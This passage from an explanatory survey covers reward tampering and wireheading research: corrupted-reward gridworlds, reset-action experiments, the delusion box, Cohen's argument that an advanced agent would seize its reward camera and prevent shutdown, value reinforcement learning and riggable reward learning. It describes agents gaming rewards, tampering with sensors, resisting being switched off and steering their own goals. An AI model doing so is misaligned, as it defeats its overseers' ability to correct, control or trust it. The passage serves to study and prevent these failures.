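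The first of the three bounds above also holds for this agent, but it is often weak. A policy that spends half its time travelling between rewarding states can average a reward of at most 1/2 per step. The bound compares it with a policy that earns 1 on every step, so for such a policy the bound is at least 1/2 even if nothing is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues say that the general agent is unsuitable for practical use because it must first estimate the value of every fixed policy.

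### The grid results and the definition

In the grid, ordinary tiles have a reward of 0.1 and goal tiles 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same tiles and the choice of threshold should make no difference. With one goal tile, the agent should pick the goal half the time and average a reward of 0.45. It should average 0.60 with two goal tiles and 0.72 with four.

The results for two and four goal tiles are close to these predictions. The worst match, 0.504 with two goals, is near the edge of what chance would produce in 100 runs. With one goal tile, a threshold of 0.2 gave 0.378, which is also plausible. But thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 gave only 0.133 and 0.049. These averages correspond to settling on the goal in about 15 and 5 runs out of 100, whereas an agent that chose evenly should have done so in about 50.

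Everitt and colleagues do not explain the drop. It cannot be due to the grid violating their assumption that high rewards are common (between 21 and 24 of the 25 tiles have a true reward of 0.1 or less), because the first bound does not use that assumption. With one goal tile, $S^\delta$ contains two tiles, one of them corrupt, so the agent should earn at least $0.8 \times 1/2$, or 0.4 per step, at a threshold of 0.8, and at least 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5. The agent in those runs must have favoured the false tile for some other reason, so the two results are poor evidence about quantilising as defined.

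Later experiments were more favourable, though the account comes from the developers. A software summary on Ecosyste.ms describes tests in three standard environments, Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball, altered so that observed and true reward differ. In all three, a quantilising agent earned more true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one trained by imitation.

### False rewards that stand out from their neighbours

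Quantilising limits the damage from a false tile without identifying it. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* proposes finding the tile by the method described earlier, which looks for states that clash, meaning that their rewards differ by more than the designer's distance $d$ between them. A state's clash can be measured by counting the other states it clashes with or by adding up the amounts by which the reward differences exceed $d$.

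Once the algorithm has marked the corrupt states, it replaces their observed rewards with the lowest values that their honest neighbours allow:

$$\text{replacement}(s) = \max_{s' \text{ honest}} \left( \dot{R}(s') - d(s, s') \right)$$

This value never exceeds the true reward, so if some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, an agent that maximises the replaced rewards will also be optimal for the true rewards.

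The researchers tested the method on two grids of 25 tiles. In the first, called Corners, the agent starts in one corner, and the goal, in the opposite corner, has a reward of 10. True rewards fall gradually with distance from the goal, to 6 at the far edges. The other two corners have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. If distance is the number of steps between tiles, an observed reward of 11 next to a reward of 7 breaks the limit. The method replaces the 11 with 6, because the neighbour with a reward of 7 is one step away. In this case, the replacement equals the true reward.

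The second grid, OnTheWay, adds two false tiles near the middle, so that the best route must cross a corrupt state. The guarantee no longer applies, but the method still worked. The table shows average total rewards, and the number of episodes each agent needed to reach its best result:

| Training | True reward, both grids | Episodes, Corners | Episodes, OnTheWay |
|---|---|---|---|
| On observed rewards | 48 | 5,421 | 4,194 |
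| On true rewards | 64 | 31,410 | 45,310 |
| On observed rewards, with detection | 64 | 57,000 | 94,380 |

The agent that trained on observed rewards went straight to the corner tile with the false reward and collected an average observed total of 73. The method with detection took about twice as many episodes as training on the true rewards. Because it examined only the tiles on each path the agent took, it also requires the stronger condition that corrupt tiles stand out along every possible path.

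These grids suit the method because their true rewards change gradually. In the 2017 grid, a goal tile with a reward of 0.9 may be surrounded by tiles with a reward of 0.1, so it stands out almost as much as the false tile. A limit on the change per step would separate the two tiles only if it lay between 0.8 and 0.9. A designer would have to know the rewards very well to choose it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a fault that would be even harder to detect this way. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps onto a tile with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that it had not found an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that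 waters everything at once. A sprinkler would also produce a sudden jump in reward, so a rule based on such jumps would have to allow both or reject both.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption* describes its assumptions as a particularly strong prior for a Bayesian agent. With such a prior, the true-reward agent would go to the goal, while the observed-reward agent would still go to a false corner.

### A bounded reward and an action that resets it

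The false tile in the 2017 grid attracts a maximising agent partly because it gives an observed reward of 1 at every step, with no limit on the total. A designer might therefore try to cap the total false reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a cap protects agents that can tamper with their own reward.

In his main task, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, and less if the agent is slow. To help it learn, the agent also has three "needs": to see something new, to pick something up and to open something. Each need lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Needs grow over time and fall when the agent satisfies them. If $D_t$ is the sum of their squares at step $t$, the extra reward for that step is $D_t - D_{t+1}$. When these differences are added up over an episode of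 $T$ steps, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that resets all three needs to zero. Taking it at the start gives a reward of 0.75. The needs then grow again, which produces negative rewards, and later resets can only recover what the agent has lost since. An episode that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75, however often the agent tampers.

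Solving the task yields more reward. On 200 sampled layouts of each task, Metoyer found solutions with one or two resets that earned at least 1.46, even after discounting later rewards. An observed-reward agent that knew the layout would therefore reset its needs once or twice and still reach the goal, so tampering would barely interfere with the task.

The agents he trained did much worse. He used PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network's action probabilities in small steps. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the task without the reset action, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset action and none did with it. DoorKey agents with the reset action collected 93% to 96% of the capped reward, but their total reward was less than half of what a good solution earned.

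These agents' choices remained close to random, and they did not become fixed on the reset action. Depending on the settings, they used it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for purely random choice. Metoyer suggests that even a random agent resets its needs often enough to collect most of the capped reward, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little effect on training. He did not test this explanation.

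Some agents without the reset action also failed to maximise their observed reward. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, many agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly, which satisfied one need while the other two stayed high. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. At a still faster rate, agents that learned the habit had an average total reward of about −0.9, much worse than they could have earned by solving the task. The habit did not persist in KeyCorridor.

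Q-learning failed in the 2017 grid because it came close to maximising observed reward, whereas Metoyer's agents failed at a task that an ideal maximiser of observed reward would have solved. The theory of the observed-reward agent therefore does not cover every way a tampering action can spoil training.

Charging the agent for each reset restored the task:

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved DoorKey |
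|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer recorded his predictions before training, including that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1. The results did not support 9 of his 23 hypotheses. He tested only two tasks and almost always used the same PPO settings. He did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents whose choices stayed nearly random. A penalty also works only if the designer knows which action tampers with the reward. In the 2017 grid, that would mean knowing which tile was false.

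## A chess player that can alter its own reward sensor

Metoyer's penalty worked because he knew which action was tampering. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) looked for a method that doesn't need this knowledge. Their example is a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a more intelligent one may find that it can alter its reward sensor to show the maximum reward whatever happens on the board. Researchers call such tampering wireheading.

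The chess player has to create the false reward, which already existed in the shower and grid examples. Everitt and Hutter show that even an agent that treats reward as evidence about which positions are good can have exactly the same reason to create it as the observed-reward agent has.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the standard model of an agent that controls its own inputs. The model places a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The box runs a program that can replace each observation with another, and the agent writes this program as part of its action. The initial program leaves every observation unchanged.

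One of their agents is a reinforcement learner modelled on AIXI, with rewards between 0 and 1. It maximises observed reward, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It may doubt at first that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, which generously assumes a reward of 1 at every step in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

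$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If the reward for a lost game is 0 instead of −1, a chess player that wins 60% of its games has an $\bar{r}$ of 0.6. It will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent explores enough to become that confident.

Agents without rewards can misuse the box too. Ring and Orseau describe a goal-seeking agent whose goal is to make certain observations, and it programs the box to show them if that is quicker than getting them from the outside world. A prediction-seeking agent makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little about the outside world from output it wrote itself.

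Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. If the replacement program always earns 0, the ideal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. The box already supplies the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if something changes its program. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems.

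### A test with a sheet of paper

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne asked how an agent might come to tamper with its reward through ordinary experience of receiving it. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the number, a program reads the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box is always right, so nobody has to specify what is good.

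Two models fit everything the agent has experienced so far. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. After that, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera records and stopping anyone from interfering.

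The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and seeks information that is worth its cost.
- It does not start out thinking the proximal model vastly less plausible than the distal one.
- Testing the two models is cheap.
- Some course of action open to the agent would let it secure its reward against human interference.
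- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how plausible the agent finds the proximal model, how much reward the test gives up and how many steps remain. For illustration, suppose the agent receives 0.6 per step by behaving as intended, and could receive 1 per step by covering the camera if the proximal model is right. Testing this means giving up one step's reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, the expected gain from testing is 0.004 for each later step, so the test is worthwhile if more than 150 steps remain. If the probability is one in a billion, more than 1.5 billion steps must remain.

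These figures explain an experiment, but the catastrophe depends on the assumptions about securing the reward. Cohen argues that people would switch off an agent they caught tampering, so an agent that plans far ahead would wait until it could prevent this. He also argues that the agent would never have enough protection, because it could always use more energy and materials to make its future reward slightly more certain, for instance by deflecting comets. In an essay republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival.

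Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most examples of reward hacking published so far are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that catastrophe becomes the usual result when a sufficiently capable system pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. If they are right, these benign examples are weak evidence about more capable agents.

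### Objections to the assumptions

Cohen himself thinks the argument doesn't apply to an ordinary chess program. The model "winning brings reward" is far simpler than one that contains the Earth, a computer on it and a simulated game inside the computer. A program that only plays chess would therefore spend no effort testing the more complicated model, and it could hardly test it by moving pieces. Everitt and Hutter's chess player must be a much more general agent that already models its own sensor.

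Designers might try to teach an agent that the distal model is correct by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that a slightly longer proximal model would still fit, in which the reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He acknowledges that many such measures might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like to see research on this.

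The argument applies less readily to a short-sighted agent. If the agent cares about only the next five rewards, a test uses up one of them. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the assumption about rational planning, although he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen discusses another objection, from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training uses reward to select some behaviours over others, so the resulting agent need not have any concept of reward or try to obtain it. Similarly, a breeder can select dogs that are good at a task without the dogs knowing about the selection. Cohen answers with an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and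 it could interfere with that observation. He accepts that a narrowly trained system might aim only to win at chess, but says that such a system has a strong built-in bias towards the distal model. His reply is therefore much stronger for agents that must work out new goals as they go than for agents whose goals training has already fixed.

### Tampering at every belief

Cohen's agent tampers after a test has changed its beliefs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a result in which the agent's beliefs make no difference. The setting is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the current state and keeps a belief about the rest. One available action permanently replaces every reward with a constant $\bar{r}$, which is more than twice the highest genuine reward. Future rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so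 this action is worth

$$\bar{r} + \gamma\bar{r} + \gamma^2\bar{r} + \dots = \frac{\bar{r}}{1-\gamma}$$

If the highest genuine reward is 1, the constant is 2.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, tampering is worth 25 and honest behaviour at most 10. Tampering is worth more in every hidden state, so it is the best choice whatever the agent believes about the state. Partial observation therefore does not affect whether the agent tampers.

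The result does not apply to the chess sensor because the sensor's maximum reading is 1, which the agent also gets by winning without altering it. An observed-reward agent would therefore gain nothing by altering the sensor if it won every game, but would gain a great deal if it lost 40% of its games.

In Nayebi's proof, the replaced signal counts as reward, so the proof applies to agents that maximise observed reward and not to the true-reward agent. The proof is part of a larger argument that no single reward signal can guarantee, in all environments of this kind, that an agent is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi instead proposes five separate scores, for deference to humans, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and task performance. He weights them so that good task performance cannot make up for a failure on safety.

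Nayebi proves that small errors in learned versions of these scores cause only a limited risk of failure. But the proof requires the learned scores to be nearly right in every possible history, including those where the agent has interfered with the program that computes them. He acknowledges that, under his design, the risk of reward hacking now depends on how good the evaluation is.

### Learning what the judge thinks

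Hibbard (2012) had instead proposed giving the agent a utility function over states of the world as its own model represents them. Such a chess player would leave the sensor alone, because altering it does not improve the position on the board. But the agent needs a good model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates this with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. The designer must also write the utility function, which is hard if the task is to make people happy, or if the agent represents the world in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

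Everitt and Hutter designed value reinforcement learning to combine the convenience of a reward signal with Hibbard's focus on the state of the world. A judge watches the game and issues a reward equal to the true utility of the position, but the sensor may change this reward before it reaches the agent. In CRMDP terms, the judge's reward is the true reward and the sensor's reading is the observed reward.

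The agent makes one decision and receives one reading. It has two sets of beliefs:

- Its predictions give the probability $B(s \mid a)$ that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and the probability $B(r \mid s)$ that the sensor will then read $r$. A state includes the condition of the sensor as well as the position on the board.
- Its beliefs about value give each possible utility function $u$ a probability $W(u)$ of being the true one. After reading $r$ in state $s$, the agent discards every function that gives $s$ a different value and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The result is $W(u \mid s, r)$.

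The value of an action is the utility that the agent expects to assign to the outcome once it has seen the reading:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s) \sum_u W(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

This looks like the objective of a true-reward agent, since it scores states by utility and uses the reading only as evidence. But every utility function that survives the reading has $u(s) = r$. The inner sum is therefore an average of numbers that all equal $r$, which gives

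$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

This is the expected observed reward. The learner makes the same choices as the observed-reward agent because it treats every reading as the judge's verdict, even when its predictions imply that the reading would be the same whatever the judge decided.

### A sure reading of 1

Suppose that rewards can be −1, 0 or 1, and that the agent wins 60% of the games it plays honestly and loses the rest, so its expected reward from an honest game is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The agent could instead abandon the game and fix the sensor at 1. It considers three utility functions equally likely. All three assign 1 to a win and −1 to a loss, but they assign −1, 0 and 1 respectively to an abandoned game.

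When the sensor reads 1, the naive learner keeps only the function that gives abandoned games a value of 1. It foresees this, so it values tampering at 1. A learner that knows the reading is fixed keeps all three functions and values the abandoned game at their prior mean, 0.

| Agent | Honest game | Abandoned game, sensor fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-reward agent | 0.2 | 1 |
| Learner that takes readings at face value | 0.2 | 1 |
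| Learner that knows the reading is fixed | 0.2 | 0 |

The naive learner's beliefs contradict each other. It is certain that the sensor will read 1, yet the utility functions it considers give that reading a probability of one third. A Bayesian with consistent beliefs cannot expect evidence to change its opinion in a particular direction, because it would already have made that change.

An example from Everitt and Hutter shows that the mistake can make an agent work against its task. The true utility function assigns −1 to a lost game, and the agent initially believes with probability 2/3 that this function is the true one. The only alternative assigns 1 to a lost game, so the agent's initial beliefs give losing an expected utility of −1/3. The naive learner still fixes its sensor at 1 and loses on purpose, and the reading of 1 convinces it that losing was the goal.

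The same problem arises for agents that learn from a person's actions or advice. They could alter their record of what the person did until it supports a goal that is easier to satisfy.

### A constraint on actions

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid actions that make the two sets of beliefs disagree. Let $W(r \mid s)$ be the total probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ a value of $r$. An action is consistency-preserving if, for every state it might lead to and every reading,

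$$B(r \mid s) = W(r \mid s)$$

Fixing the sensor at 1 fails this test, because the agent predicts a reading of 1 with certainty while its utility functions give that reading a probability of one third. Honest play passes, so the constrained agent plays chess. In a won position, both probabilities of reading 1 are 100%, and in a lost position, both probabilities of reading −1 are 100%.

To see why the incentive disappears in general, consider how likely the agent expects a utility function to seem after the reading. Under the constraint, we can replace $B(r \mid s)$ with $W(r \mid s)$, which then cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule:

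$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, W(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r W(r \mid s)\, \frac{W(u)\, W(r \mid s, u)}{W(r \mid s)} = W(u)$$

Here $W(r \mid s, u)$ is 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. The value of an action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u W(u)\, u(s)$$

The reading no longer appears, so the agent can raise the value only by reaching a better state. It still learns from the reading it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

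A practical advantage of the constraint is that the designer does not have to list the actions that tamper with the sensor or locate the sensor in the agent's representation of the world. The agent only has to compare two of its own probabilities.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could work correctly, reverse the sign of every reward, or be stuck at the lowest reward, −3, or the highest, 3. The agent could go to any state. The observed-reward agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent first had to work out its beliefs about ten possible utility functions from its reward predictions, using two states known to have working sensors. It did this accurately, and under most settings the constraint allowed it to choose only states with working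 sensors.

The experiment confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about agents that must learn how their sensors work. Everitt and Hutter built the agent's reward predictions from an exact description of all four sensor conditions, a description that a designer would rarely have.

### Where the constraint can fail

The theorem covers a single decision. In a longer task, the agent's beliefs about the utility function change as it learns. An agent that scored each step by its current beliefs would have a reason to avoid learning, since its later self would pursue a different goal. Everitt and Hutter therefore designed their agent to score outcomes by its future beliefs, but left a proof for multiple steps to later work. Over many steps, an agent may also be able to steer what it learns, even with an accurate sensor.

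*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a later paper by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, considers agents that might rewrite the reward function itself. Under its principle of current-RF optimization, an agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. The principle does not address a sensor that feeds false information into an unchanged function.

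The two sets of beliefs must also match exactly whenever the sensor reports the true reward. Suppose the agent predicts a 99% chance that a won game will give a reading of 1, while its utility functions imply 100%. The constraint then rules out normal play as well as tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving one set of beliefs from the other, as in the experiment, but leave open how well this would work with approximations or with infinitely many utility functions.

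Some altered sensors pass the test. In the example above, the agent could abandon the game and rewire the sensor to swap 1 and −1. It would still expect each of the three readings with probability one third, so its beliefs would match. The agent gains nothing by doing this, but if it did so anyway, it would learn that abandoned games are good exactly when the judge thinks they are bad.

Everitt and Hutter rule out such cases by also assuming that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it. They argue that tampering usually takes effort, so an agent with no incentive to tamper is unlikely to do it. The house robot's faulty shower violates this assumption, and a robot that trusts its readings will conclude that the true reward for showering is 1.

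### What the agent believes about its sensor

In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter consider an agent with an explicit model of its sensor. The model gives the probability of each reading for every state and every verdict by the judge. Such an agent could maximise the judge's expected reward directly, and is in effect the true-reward agent later studied in the 2017 paper. Everitt and Hutter thought it would probably solve the problem, but feared that designers could not specify the sensor model in most settings. They introduced the constraint to avoid needing one.

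The true-reward agent avoids tampering only so far as its beliefs model tampering. Suppose it alters the sensor while exploring, abandons the game and reads 1. Let $t$ be the probability it had given to the sensor being stuck at 1 after the change, and suppose the sensor is otherwise honest. An honest sensor would read 1 a third of the time, so the calculation used for the shower now gives the abandoned game an expected true reward of

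$$\frac{1-t}{1+2t}$$

With $t$ at 10%, this is 0.75, and the agent prefers the abandoned game to an honest one worth 0.2. It returns to chess only if $t$ was above 4/7, or about 57%. As in the shower example, more readings do not help. If none of the environments the agent considers contains a stuck sensor, it becomes certain that abandoned games deserve the maximum reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the general point that when reward depends on a hidden state, an agent may be unable to learn to act well even in environments without traps.

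A perfect model of the sensor also doesn't prevent tampering if the agent might be wrong about what the judge values. Everitt and Hutter describe a utility function that scores each state by whatever the sensor reads there. Every reading is consistent with this function, so no reading can be evidence against it. If the true-reward agent gives the function a probability of $k$, and expects an abandoned game to be worth 0 if the function is wrong, then fixing the sensor at 1 has an expected value of $k$, and the agent will tamper if $k$ is above 20%.

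This agent could not learn whether the judge cares about the board or the reading by covering the sensor with Cohen's sheet of paper, because in either case it expects the sensor to show what is on the paper. Everitt and Hutter suggest allowing only utility functions that do not depend on the sensor's condition, which again requires the designer to separate the sensor from the rest of the world in the agent's model.

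## A child who chooses which parent to ask

In a CRMDP, the environment fixes the true reward of every state. The house robot can be wrong about the true reward for showering, but it can't change that reward. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents whose reward function is instead whatever a learning process infers from their experience. Because the agent acts while it is still learning, its actions can affect which reward function is inferred. An agent that tries to maximise the "true" reward may therefore choose actions that determine which reward function counts as true.

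In this example, a child asks one parent for career advice and accepts the answer, "banker" or "doctor", as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts the reward function $R_B$, which gives a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", the child adopts $R_D$, which gives a reward of 1, because the example assumes that bankers earn reward more easily. The child knows all this before it chooses which parent to ask.

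### Three beliefs about the parents

The rule that turns an answer into a career stays the same throughout. Only the child's beliefs about its parents vary:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Expected reward, mother | Expected reward, father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
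| Their answers are independent | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact whichever one it asks. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking. It picks its own career by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother.

If the parents' answers are independent, the child has no reason to prefer either parent, since the odds are the same. But there is a 25% chance that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", in which case the child's choice of parent still determines its career. The child then has as much power over its career as before, but does not know which parent would give which answer.

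### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Let $h$ be a complete history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed by the end. A learning process gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

This resembles the true-reward agent's objective, because it averages over the reward functions that might be correct. But $P(R \mid h)$ can be any rule, and need not come from beliefs about the world.

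A learning process is uninfluenceable if it does come from such beliefs. There must be some assignment $P(R \mid \mu)$ of reward functions to environments for which

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, b(\mu \mid h)$$

where $b(\mu \mid h)$ is the agent's belief about the environment after $h$. The agent then learns about its reward function only by learning which environment it is in.

A process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the reward function it expects to end up with. At any point in a history, the average

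$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

over the ways the history might continue must be the same for every policy $\pi$. The result is itself a reward function. For the child with independent parents, it is half of $R_B$ plus half of $R_D$, whichever parent the child asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see this, substitute the first definition into the second:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, b(\mu \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, b(\mu)$$

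On average, a Bayesian agent's beliefs after an observation equal its prior beliefs, so the policy drops out of the right-hand side. The sensor reading dropped out of the constrained chess player's objective for the same reason.

The true-reward agent of a CRMDP is uninfluenceable because each environment it considers includes its own true reward function. The agent therefore cannot switch itself to an easier goal, but it can still reach a wrong conclusion, as the robot could about the shower.

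The converse fails for the child with independent parents. In one environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of $R_B$. This environment is still possible after her answer, so it would have to assign probability 1 to $R_B$. A child who asks the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so the same environment would have to assign probability 1 to $R_D$ as well, but it cannot assign probability 1 to both.

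In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guessed that an uninfluenceable process is like a medical treatment that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one is like a treatment whose effects average out to zero, though it may help some patients and harm others.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, we can find an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided that we may enlarge the set of environments and invent new reward functions. For the child with independent parents, new reward functions are enough:

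| Environment | Invented reward function | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" | $1.5 R_B - 0.5 R_D$ | 14.5 |
| The parents disagree, either way round | $0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D$ | 5.5 |
| Both say "doctor" | $1.5 R_D - 0.5 R_B$ | −3.5 |

After hearing "banker" from one parent, the child thinks it equally likely that the other would agree or disagree, so it expects a reward of (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10. After "doctor" it expects (−3.5 + 5.5)/2 = 1. These are the original values, so the child behaves as before. But it is hard to see why a family that agrees on medicine should make the child's career worth −3.5. The theorem guarantees that an equivalent exists, but not that its reward functions make sense. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the paper, the enlarged set may have to include "impossible" environments.

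### Processes that only look like learning

The same post describes a coin that someone has tossed and left on a rock. An agent will adopt one of two reward functions depending on which side it later sees. It starts with even odds and updates on what it observes, as an ordinary learner would, but it can choose the result if it can turn the coin over before looking.

A more surprising example uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It could ask a random guard immediately and believe the answer, which is foolish but uninfluenceable. If the guard says "cake", then either he is truthful and people prefer cake, or he is lying and they prefer death. The agent has learned a real fact, though it may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

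A second procedure is to work out which guard is truthful and, once certain, to ask that guard. This sounds more sensible than the first procedure but, unlike it, is riggable. Suppose death is easier to provide than cake, and the guard who is probably truthful will probably say "cake". The agent can avoid ever becoming certain, or can first force that guard to say "death".

### An agent that would rather lose at chess

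An unriggable process can also go badly wrong if the agent can influence it. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally receives a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it receives 1 if the other side wins instead.

The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But swapping changes which goal goes with which colour, and the agent reverses its goal because losing is easier than winning. If it wins 60% of its games when it tries to, and can lose almost every game on purpose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.6 to nearly 1.

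The partial converse also applies to this process, so the same reversal is optimal under some uninfluenceable process. An uninfluenceable process therefore does not guarantee sensible behaviour unless the designer has also assigned sensible reward functions to the environments.

### A loss under every candidate reward

Riggable processes allow something worse. Return to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother now costs 1, whatever career the child adopts:

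| Choice | Total according to $R_B$ | Total according to $R_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

The reward for asking the father is higher than the reward for asking the mother under both $R_B$ and $R_D$. But the child will apply $R_B$ if it asks the mother and $R_D$ if it asks the father, so it compares a reward of 9 for asking the mother under $R_B$ with a reward of 1 for asking the father under $R_D$. It asks the mother, even though this guarantees a loss under either function.

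A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes a more disturbing version, in which an agent can either ask a person if they want heroin or give it without asking. If it gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and adopts a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it adopts one that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking. Asking is better by 2 under either function, but the agent gives the heroin because it compares the 5 it would get for giving with the 1 it would get for asking. The commenter found it strange that the agent knows in advance how its action will change its mind.

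Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts this kind of certain loss. With two candidate reward functions, the odds of ending up with each are the same under every policy, so a policy that is sure to do better under both also has the higher expected value. They also prove that every riggable process leads to a certain loss for some choice of reward functions. If a riggable process turns out to be harmless, that is only because of the particular reward functions it chooses between.

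### The parents on a grid

To see whether a simple learning algorithm would show these faults, the researchers placed the agent on a 4 × 3 grid. Money lies one square north of the starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent adopts the career named by the first parent it reaches. If it asks neither parent, its reward is the average of the banker's and the doctor's.

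They compared this agent with a counterfactual agent, for which the correct career is the one the mother would name if asked. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set of beliefs. The table gives the value of the learned policies when the mother's answer determines the true reward.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
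|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
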